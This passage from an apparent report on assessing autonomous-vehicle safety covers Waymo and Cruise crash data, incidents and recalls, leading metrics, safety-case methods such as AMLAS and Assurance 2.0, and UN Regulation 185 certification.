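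Nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, but excluding other drivers would have to lower the human crash rate a great deal to reverse the result. If drunk drivers covered 2% of the miles and had 20% of the injury crashes, excluding them would lower the human rate by 18%. Waymo's rate would still be about 78% lower than that.

### Independent evidence and other operators

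The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that operators had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. Of the 736 public-road crashes that remained, they kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

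Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 64, the 68% reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is the best reason to believe that Waymo's result does not depend on choices the company made in its own favour.

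IIHS's results varied more between cities. Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison may make Waymo look somewhat worse than it is, because people fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would report.

Other operators are much harder to judge because they don't publish how far they drive without a human. IIHS found 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox, which could be a good or bad record depending on the mileage. The Next Web (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into another operator, Avride, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. Those crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but calculating a crash rate would also require Avride's mileage.

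*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which does not require the missing mileage data, so it can include every operator that files reports. This method can identify an unusual pattern but cannot show whether the cars are safe. Rear-end collisions account for 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and about 17% of those expected from human drivers. The mix alone suggests that Waymo has a problem with rear-end crashes, but it has about half as many per mile as human drivers do.

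### Why the data do not yet settle deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its 271 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, so even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that Waymo does no worse than human drivers. The national death rate Kalra and Paddock used also includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

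Only three crashes are in the category of serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, though Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not get a police report. Three cases are too few to tell whether the mix of injuries differs from that in crashes by human drivers, so they don't show that deaths have fallen by 95%.

Individual deaths are also hard to interpret. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a Dallas crash in which a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting such cases regardless of fault avoids arguments over blame, but one or two of them can make up most of a total this small.

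### Leading metrics and how well they predict injuries

Waiting for injuries is slow and costs people their health, so engineers look for events that occur more often and precede them. Time to collision is the most common measure of a near miss. For a car following another vehicle, it is

TTC = d/(v₁ − v₂)

where d is the gap, v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the gap is 20 metres and the speeds are 15 and 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. Testers typically count a conflict when it falls below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

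Time to collision doesn't reflect how severe the collision would be. It is one second for a car closing on a wall at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and also for a car closing on stopped traffic at 20 metres per second from 20 metres away, but the first crash might dent a bumper while the second might kill someone. The measure also doesn't capture the danger of following another car closely at the same speed, because the gap isn't shrinking, although any sudden braking by the car in front would cause a crash.

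Hard braking is easier to record because it requires data only on the car's own motion. Some evidence suggests that it predicts crashes for human drivers. Simons-Morton and colleagues (2012) put instruments in the cars of 42 newly licensed teenagers and found a correlation of about 0.6 between sudden manoeuvres, including hard braking, and crashes or near crashes. But that correlation doesn't separate crashes from near crashes, and very few of the events involved injuries. Hard braking may also mean something different in a driverless car. Teenagers often brake hard after a lapse in attention, whereas software may do so for an object that isn't there, or because it has detected a child sooner than a person would.

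Minor crashes are an imperfect guide to serious ones. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The change in speed is among the best predictors of injury in collisions between vehicles, so a count that gives these collisions the same weight as a high-speed impact is a poor measure of harm. Kusano and colleagues' two figures, 55% for police-reported crashes and 80% for injuries, show how much the measures can differ.

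Rule violations, such as running a red light, reveal dangers that have not yet caused even a near miss. Their value as evidence depends partly on the rule. Stopping slightly over a line is illegal but endangers no one, while a car that passes a stopped school bus may hit a child next time. The number of tickets depends on how closely police are watching as well as on how the car drives, so video or the car's own logs give a better count of violations.

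Disengagements are the weakest of these measures for comparing companies. California required companies that tested with safety drivers to report each time a driver took over or the automation handed back control. A company that tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the software is identical. A company can also lower its count by testing on quiet suburban streets. Rewarding low counts is dangerous because it discourages safety drivers from taking over. Once the safety driver is gone, there is nobody in the car to disengage the automation, though the car may still ask a remote worker for help. The count can be useful within one company if the routes and instructions stay the same.

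### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted what others would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on.

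Waymo first recorded the behaviour on 22 September and sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 cases. In one, according to the district's letter as GovTech quoted it, the student was "still in the road" when the car drove past. Unsurprisingly, none of these cases affected Waymo's injury statistics. By the zero-failure bound, 19 passes without a collision cannot rule out a collision rate as high as 15% per pass.

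The problem continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The failure came from the remote assistance service, so a test of the software alone would have missed it.

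Five human drivers passed the same bus, so a comparison with people might make Waymo look no worse than average on this rule, though nobody has published a good rate for either. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, and it was right not to treat their behaviour as an excuse.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix was complete. The fix may still have helped, because the fleet was growing and the period after the fix was much longer. The inquiry has yet to reach a finding. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo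 says it has had no citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it. Comparing the number of passes per thousand encounters with stopped buses before and after the fix would be a much better test of whether it worked.

### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

In April 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, however, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Cruise had 59 and 64 crashes per million miles in San Francisco under its two driverless permits, compared with 14 for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. They also list a much higher estimate of 50.5 for human ride-hail drivers.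 The two human estimates probably differ because some sources include far more minor collisions than others. Cruise's crash rates were about four times the lower human estimate, but only 17% and 27% above the higher one.

Neither comparison covered what a car does after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, and she was seriously injured.

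In its recall report to NHTSA that November, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise traced the failure to the system that detected and classified collisions. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By that estimate, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have had about a 5% to 39% chance of such a collision, so a crash count was an unreliable way to find the fault. Testers could have staged the situation with a dummy, but only if they had thought to test for a person trapped under the car.

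An ordinary crash count would have recorded the event as one injury crash that a human driver started. The count would not have shown the dragging, which was the part Cruise could most clearly have prevented.

The case also showed how much crash data depend on the company that supplies them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. In a 2024 consent order with NHTSA, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging.

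### The dispute over "safer than a human driver"

Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, argued that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles would lead to more deaths. They compared a policy that allows driverless cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures with different rates of adoption and improvement. In nearly all of them, the early policy saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Early cars prevent some deaths immediately, and experience from their use may help later cars improve sooner.

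The calculation depends on knowing when cars have become 10% safer. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths by Kalra and Paddock's method would take about 51 billion miles. A regulator who adopted the early policy would therefore be approving cars that might be 10% safer or somewhat worse. The argument also depends on the public continuing to accept the cars after a serious failure. Cruise's fate suggests that a company can set itself back by releasing a poor system early, though Waymo kept growing.

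Waymo's record supports part of Kalra and Groves's argument. If Waymo's estimates are right, and its trips replaced a similar distance of human driving, its cars have prevented about 840 injury crashes. A rule that kept the cars off the road until the evidence on deaths was complete would have allowed most of those crashes to happen.

Koopman objects that an average can improve even while something unacceptable is happening. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the legal scholar William Widen argue that safety also requires avoiding negligent driving and not transferring risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, 20 of them pedestrians. A driverless fleet that killed 80 people, 40 of them pedestrians, would reduce total deaths by 20% but double pedestrian deaths.

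So far, Waymo's record shows no such shift between broad groups. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, and by at least 65% in every city. But the groups most likely to be harmed by a specific fault are much smaller. Human drivers would be expected to have 93 pedestrian injury crashes, so a group that accounted for 1% of them would have about one. Waymo could therefore triple the risk to road workers or to children boarding buses without a clear change in the injury data.

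The record largely supports Koopman on negligent driving. In 2025 Waymo recalled software after 16 collisions with gates, chains and other barriers, none of which caused an injury. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) quotes NHTSA's view that several incidents under investigation involved objects "that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A low injury rate does not excuse such mistakes, just as twenty years without a crash does not give a driver the right to pass a stopped school bus.

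Sometimes it is hard to say what careful driving would have required. NHTSA records that on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but NHTSA asked whether it should already have been going more slowly, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around it.

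In spring 2026, Waymo restricted its freeway driving because of trouble around construction zones. It recalled the software in June and, according to NHTSA, began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries, but California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of them. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the comparison was not evidence against the ban.

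Kalra and Groves are right about the harm of keeping a much safer fleet off the road, and Koopman is right that a fleet's average safety record can't excuse a known fault. Regulators can often act on both points by restricting where or when the cars drive. California's ban applied only to freeways, so Waymo's city service kept running. Austin's school district requested a narrower restriction, asking Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so. A pause of a few hours on school days would have protected those students while Waymo worked on the fault, and its cars could have carried passengers the rest of the day.

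## From test results to a safety case

Simulations, benchmark scores and crash records each give different information about a system. A developer writing a safety case has to explain how these results together support a conclusion about safety.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians". Evidence is a record of something engineers observed or calculated, such as a test report. An argument is an explanation of why evidence or smaller claims justify a larger claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

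### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. One neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and another checks whether the image resembles the training data. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full force. The operational design domain (ODD) is a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

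The top claim is that SMIRK brakes if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. At a workshop, the engineers identified two hazards. The car could fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They set requirements for each hazard and argued that a detector meeting them all supports the top claim.

The table gives a simplified version with one requirement for each hazard. Any use on real roads would depend on the claims in the last two rows.

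| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Can testing support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians and ghost braking are the only hazards | A hazard workshop | The engineers overlooked nothing | Not fully: a test can reveal a new hazard but can't show that none remain |
| A detector that meets the limits below makes the braking safe enough | 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with another object | The scenarios include the hard cases | Partly |
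| It misses a pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 metres | Misses in 3.2% of 92,592 test images | The test pedestrians resemble those it will meet | Yes, for similar images |
| It makes a false detection in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres | False detections in 0.015% of 158,066 test images | Cubes and pyramids can stand in for everything else on a road | Yes, for those shapes |
| The results hold on real roads | None | The simulator's images and radar signals match real ones | Yes, but only with real-world tests |
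| Drivers use it only within its ODD | A written description of the ODD | Something enforces the limits | No: this needs checks during use |

A long list of test results can distract readers from the second claim, that the limits were strict enough. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres from the car and ran toward it. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely slowed it. Both runs passed because the criterion required only that SMIRK brake.

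### How AMLAS builds the argument

Borg and colleagues followed a method from the University of York, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages:

1. Scoping. Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the learned component. If a conventional backup could catch its errors, the component may have less to do.
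2. Safety requirements. They turn these duties into quantities that a model can meet or miss. "Identify pedestrians" might become a limit on misses, plus a rule that the box the model draws around a person be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.
3. Data management. They specify what the data must contain and collect three separate sets, for development, internal testing and final verification. SMIRK's team kept its only child and its only road worker for verification.
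4. Model learning. Developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and select one using the internal test data.
5. Model verification. People independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen, and try to make it fail. For SMIRK, a different company did this.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios, and arrange to monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages. If a detector needs daylight, for example, the car should measure the light and hand control to the driver when it fades.

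At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template that links their evidence to a claim. A failure at one stage may send them back to an earlier one. Even for SMIRK's tiny ODD, the process required 34 documents, datasets and other items.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models that developers train on labelled data before release. It takes the system's safety requirements and acceptable level of risk as inputs, so a team can follow every stage and still end up with limits that are too loose. SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy came from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The SMIRK team checked in simulation that the figure worked but, unlike Pai with the airport sign detector, did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.

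### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily someone could control it. The ratings determine how rigorous the development must be. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that the standard also requires a safety case.

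SMIRK's team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. They gave ghost braking a very low controllability rating because the driver has no chance to counteract it. A developer who put the same detector in a driverless car would have to rate missed pedestrians again, because no driver could step in.

A detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning, so engineers use ISO 21448 alongside ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the data suit those requirements, test and analyse the component, monitor it in use, and argue that the remaining risk from its errors is acceptable.

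UL 4600 is an American standard for whole autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires an independently assessed safety case and lists the topics the case has to address. It leaves the choice of tests and thresholds mostly to the developer, who has to justify them.

Some engineers use UL 4600's list of topics as a checklist. This is a good way to find omissions, but it only shows that the developer did something about each topic. SMIRK's team could truthfully tick "tested on independent data", but in a safety case they also have to argue that simulated pedestrians are an adequate substitute for real ones, which is much harder.

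### Hazard analysis and mathematical proof

Hazard analysis helps testers decide what to test. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) recommends methods such as Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT. An engineer using STPA asks, for each action a system can perform, when it would be dangerous to perform it, not to perform it, to mistime it or to stop it too soon. SMIRK's two hazards cover the first two cases. The other two would lead to tests of late braking and of brakes that release while the pedestrian is still in the road.

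Testing samples the possible inputs, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Researchers have proved that a neural network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, gives no inconsistent alerts within certain regions. The proof covers the network's calculations but not the accuracy of the sensor readings, so an aircraft with a wrong distance reading could still receive consistent but dangerous advice.

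Proofs about images are harder to use. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer for one image will stay the same if every pixel value changes by less than 0.06. Such a proof gives almost no assurance about rain, which changes many pixels by much more than that. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch suggests limiting formal verification to parts such as the planner, where engineers can state precisely what they want. Attempting a proof can also uncover cases that the specification left out.

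Large models make the problem worse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends Simplex, in which a learned controller normally operates the vehicle while a monitor supervises it, and a simpler controller takes over when the monitor detects danger. Like the separate safe-stop system that Zhao and colleagues described, the simpler controller is easier to verify but can't help if nothing detects the danger.

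### A runtime monitor and its side effects

SMIRK's second neural network is a runtime monitor, which limits what the detector can make the car do. It compresses and then reconstructs the part of the image around the detected object. Because the network was trained on images of pedestrians, it should reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, the monitor rejects the object, and SMIRK ignores it from then on.

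The team needed the monitor because the detector alone made false detections in 0.21% of the verification images within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate. The monitor cut false detections to 0.015%. But it also rejected real people, so SMIRK missed a pedestrian in 3.2% of images within 50 metres, up from 0.18%. The team switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians.

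In total, the monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses. These counts don't show whether it would do more harm than good on a road, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian, but they do show that a monitor that prevents action is only as safe as doing nothing. Stopping an emergency brake can kill someone, whereas stopping an AI agent from issuing a refund is usually harmless.

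### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason an argument could be wrong. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) make the search for defeaters a central part of writing a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that a system is reliable because it "passed N tests". An unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually, if the testers ignored its failures along the way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore change the claim to say that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and that no other failures were observed.

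SMIRK's published results contain at least two defeaters. One concerns a requirement for sequences of five images. As written, the requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor on, SMIRK missed that often in 2.3% of sequences, which the team reported as a pass. Either the written requirement or the table is wrong, and if the table is wrong, SMIRK failed the requirement.

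The other involves the road worker. The verification images showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, in roughly equal numbers. The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. SMIRK therefore missed him in more than 8% of the images of him within that distance, above the 7% limit that the pooled figure comfortably met. The most likely cause is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. The team considered children the most difficult group and checked the limits separately for them, but not for the road worker.

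SMIRK did brake in all four of the simulated scenarios with the road worker. To judge how much this evidence is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure of its weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. Suppose the claim is that SMIRK brakes for road workers 99% of the time, and the alternative is 90%. The chance of four successes out of four is 96% in the first case and 66% in the second, so the weight is only 0.19. A hundred successes out of a hundred would bring it close to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact figures, but even a rough judgement would show that four scenarios don't answer the objection.

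When the people writing a safety case find a defeater, they have to refute it, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the doubt that remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the case has failed if the doubt is significant and they can do none of these.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes the methods of 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. All of them used review by colleagues or outsiders, 12 looked for defeaters, and 9 used checklists. One described a team that had already written a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 new problems, about a dozen of them hard to fix.

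The interviewees also described drawbacks to using defeaters. Nobody knows when to stop looking for them, and an author can reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then "resolve" it, which makes the case look more thoroughly challenged than it was. Review is also a weak point, because some reviewers check the spelling and layout, and only five interviewees described reviews that examine whether each step follows from the one below it.

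### Whether confidence can be a number

Several researchers have proposed calculating confidence in the top claim from confidence in the claims below it. In the simplest case, the top claim follows strictly from independent claims, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply their probabilities. Ten claims at 95% each give 60%. If the claims aren't independent, subtracting the total doubt (ten times 5%) from 100% gives a lower limit of 50%. More elaborate methods need more inputs. Diemert and colleagues mention one that requires about two numbers for every item in the argument, or roughly 1,000 for an industrial safety case with 500 items.

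Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Most proposers had offered one worked example in which their technique gave a plausible answer. When Graydon and Holloway altered the examples slightly, every technique could produce an implausible answer.

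Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and only 2 had used one on a real system. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one. The one clear supporter found that experts gave better judgements when reacting to a proposed figure than when producing their own.

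The sceptics are right to distrust the overall figure. It looks measured, but it multiplies a measured failure rate, such as one from 3,000 independent test runs, by an opinion, such as "90% confident that the hazard list is complete". The calculation can still help to find weak points. If raising confidence in the simulator from 60% to 90% changes the total far more than another million test images would, the developer knows to spend money on the simulator next.

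### Nimrod and the problem of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role.

Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, the people involved assumed the aircraft were "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a tick-box exercise. It missed the risk of the fire that destroyed XV230.

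According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues that the problem is not just carelessness, because safety cases encourage confirmation bias. This is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. An author whose task is to show that a system is safe has little reason to look for signs that it isn't. Hobbs also reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

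Haddon-Cave instead concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, so he blamed the way people had done the work. Both views fit the facts of the accident, because the team could have found the leak risk but nothing in its task encouraged it to look for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, and designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter it. Authors have to record their defeaters and how they dealt with them. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The countercase is the most promising part of their reply, because it gives somebody a reason to find faults. The original authors' list of defeaters is less reassuring, because a team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" can easily list weak objections and refute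 them all.

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped write AMLAS, take the risk of confirmation bias seriously but reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost, so safety cases are not unusual in lacking this evidence. The team's discovery of 25 new problems is encouraging, but it is a single anecdote, and it is better evidence for searching for defeaters than for the safety cases the team had written before.

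Researchers could test directly whether a safety case helps teams find design flaws. They could plant known flaws in the design documents for a system like SMIRK, give some teams the documents alone and others a safety case as well, and count how many flaws each team found. A third group could write a countercase, which would also test Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to Leveson.

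## How vehicles, aircraft and medical devices are certified

Once a developer has gathered its evidence, someone has to decide whether the system may go on sale. Regulators of vehicles, aircraft and medical devices ask for different evidence, and their certificates mean different things.

| | Driverless vehicles, UN Regulation 185 | Aircraft software | Medical devices, usual US route |
|---|---|---|---|
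| Main evidence | An audit of the maker, a safety case and several kinds of test | Records of a development process that is stricter for more dangerous functions | A comparison with a device already on sale |
| Who judges it | A national approval authority | An aviation authority, partly through company staff it has authorised | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| What the certificate asserts | The vehicle type meets the regulation | The aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
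| After an update | The maker needs further approval if the update affects what the authority approved | Engineers verify the affected parts again, and the authority approves major changes | The maker needs new clearance for significant changes, unless the FDA has agreed to them in advance |

### The steps of UN Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same requirements for self-driving vehicles under two agreements, because countries belong to different ones. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains how the agreements differ. Under the 1958 agreement, which includes UN Regulation 185, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is part of a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, which suits the United States, Canada and China.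 Both sets of rules cover systems that do all the driving, but not those that assist a driver.

To gain approval, a manufacturer must first have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, overseeing suppliers and responding to incidents throughout the automated system's life. The authority audits these procedures. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that the draft GTR did not specify how often audits should happen, what qualifications auditors needed or whether one country would accept another's audit. A lenient audit in one country could affect many others if they accepted it. Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence applied to countries that only receive approved vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority granting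 the approval.

The manufacturer then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that no single method is sufficient. ISO/PAS 34506 can help manufacturers meet the draft's credibility criteria for simulators. The Alliance objected that these criteria even required records of individual simulation staff's qualifications, and argued that authorities should judge a simulator's outputs instead. Agreement with track tests is better evidence than staff qualifications, but nobody can stage every simulated event on a track. The competence of the people who built the model matters more where there is no real result for comparison.

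The third step is the safety case, which has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The draft called for an independent review but, according to the Alliance, did not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. An employee has an additional reason to avoid delaying a launch, although using an outside reviewer does not guarantee safety either, since QinetiQ's independent role did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod.

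The authority assesses the safety case and may run its own confirmatory tests. The European Commission proposed, in wording recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the choice of test scenarios depend on the system, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in the safety case. This makes the tests relevant to the vehicle, but an assessor who tests only the scenarios the manufacturer considered is unlikely to find problems the manufacturer missed.

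A system can still be approved after failing a confirmatory test. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which repeats the test. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it has to develop a remedy. If the results differ, the two sides discuss why and agree on what to do next. This protects manufacturers from badly run tests, but it could miss intermittent faults. A system that fails a scenario one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single repeat, but only about a 1% chance of passing 20 in a row. Both sides should therefore run the scenario many times before they conclude that the first failure was a mistake.

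After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026) describes three layers of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on critical and significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The Alliance thought the thresholds would catch trivial cases, since "medical attention" might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and a car might need towing because of minor damage to a sensor. Consumer Reports wanted more detail, including whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether a remote worker was involved and how far the fleet had driven. Mileage seems the most important addition, because operators such as Zoox are hard to judge without it.

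Regulators are also looking into leading metrics. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission presented the UN group with research on a US dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for time to collision. Both scores are good, but recognising a crash from the vehicle's movements is easier than predicting which of two fleets will have more crashes next year.

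### Missing thresholds and unfinished guidance

Because the UN rules rely heavily on audit and argument, they leave many thresholds open. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft rules, notes that they do not prescribe a single performance metric. It would be hard to cover both a shuttle on a mapped loop and a taxi on a motorway with a fixed set of tests. However, this flexibility means that two authorities could disagree about the same evidence.

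Consumer Reports and the Alliance agree that the comparison with a careful human driver is hard to apply. Consumer Reports asks for objective criteria, so that manufacturers can certify compliance and NHTSA can check it. The Alliance says the benchmark is currently impossible to quantify and prefers to rely, for now, on the absence of "unreasonable risk". Under that standard, someone would still have to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

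Draft guidance would let manufacturers choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal that each manufacturer explain its method, with no approach presumed better than another. One company could compare crash rates, while another could model a driver's reaction time in selected scenarios. As Cruise's record showed, the choice of human benchmark can greatly change the result. Authorities should at least ask what the result would have been under the methods the manufacturer rejected.

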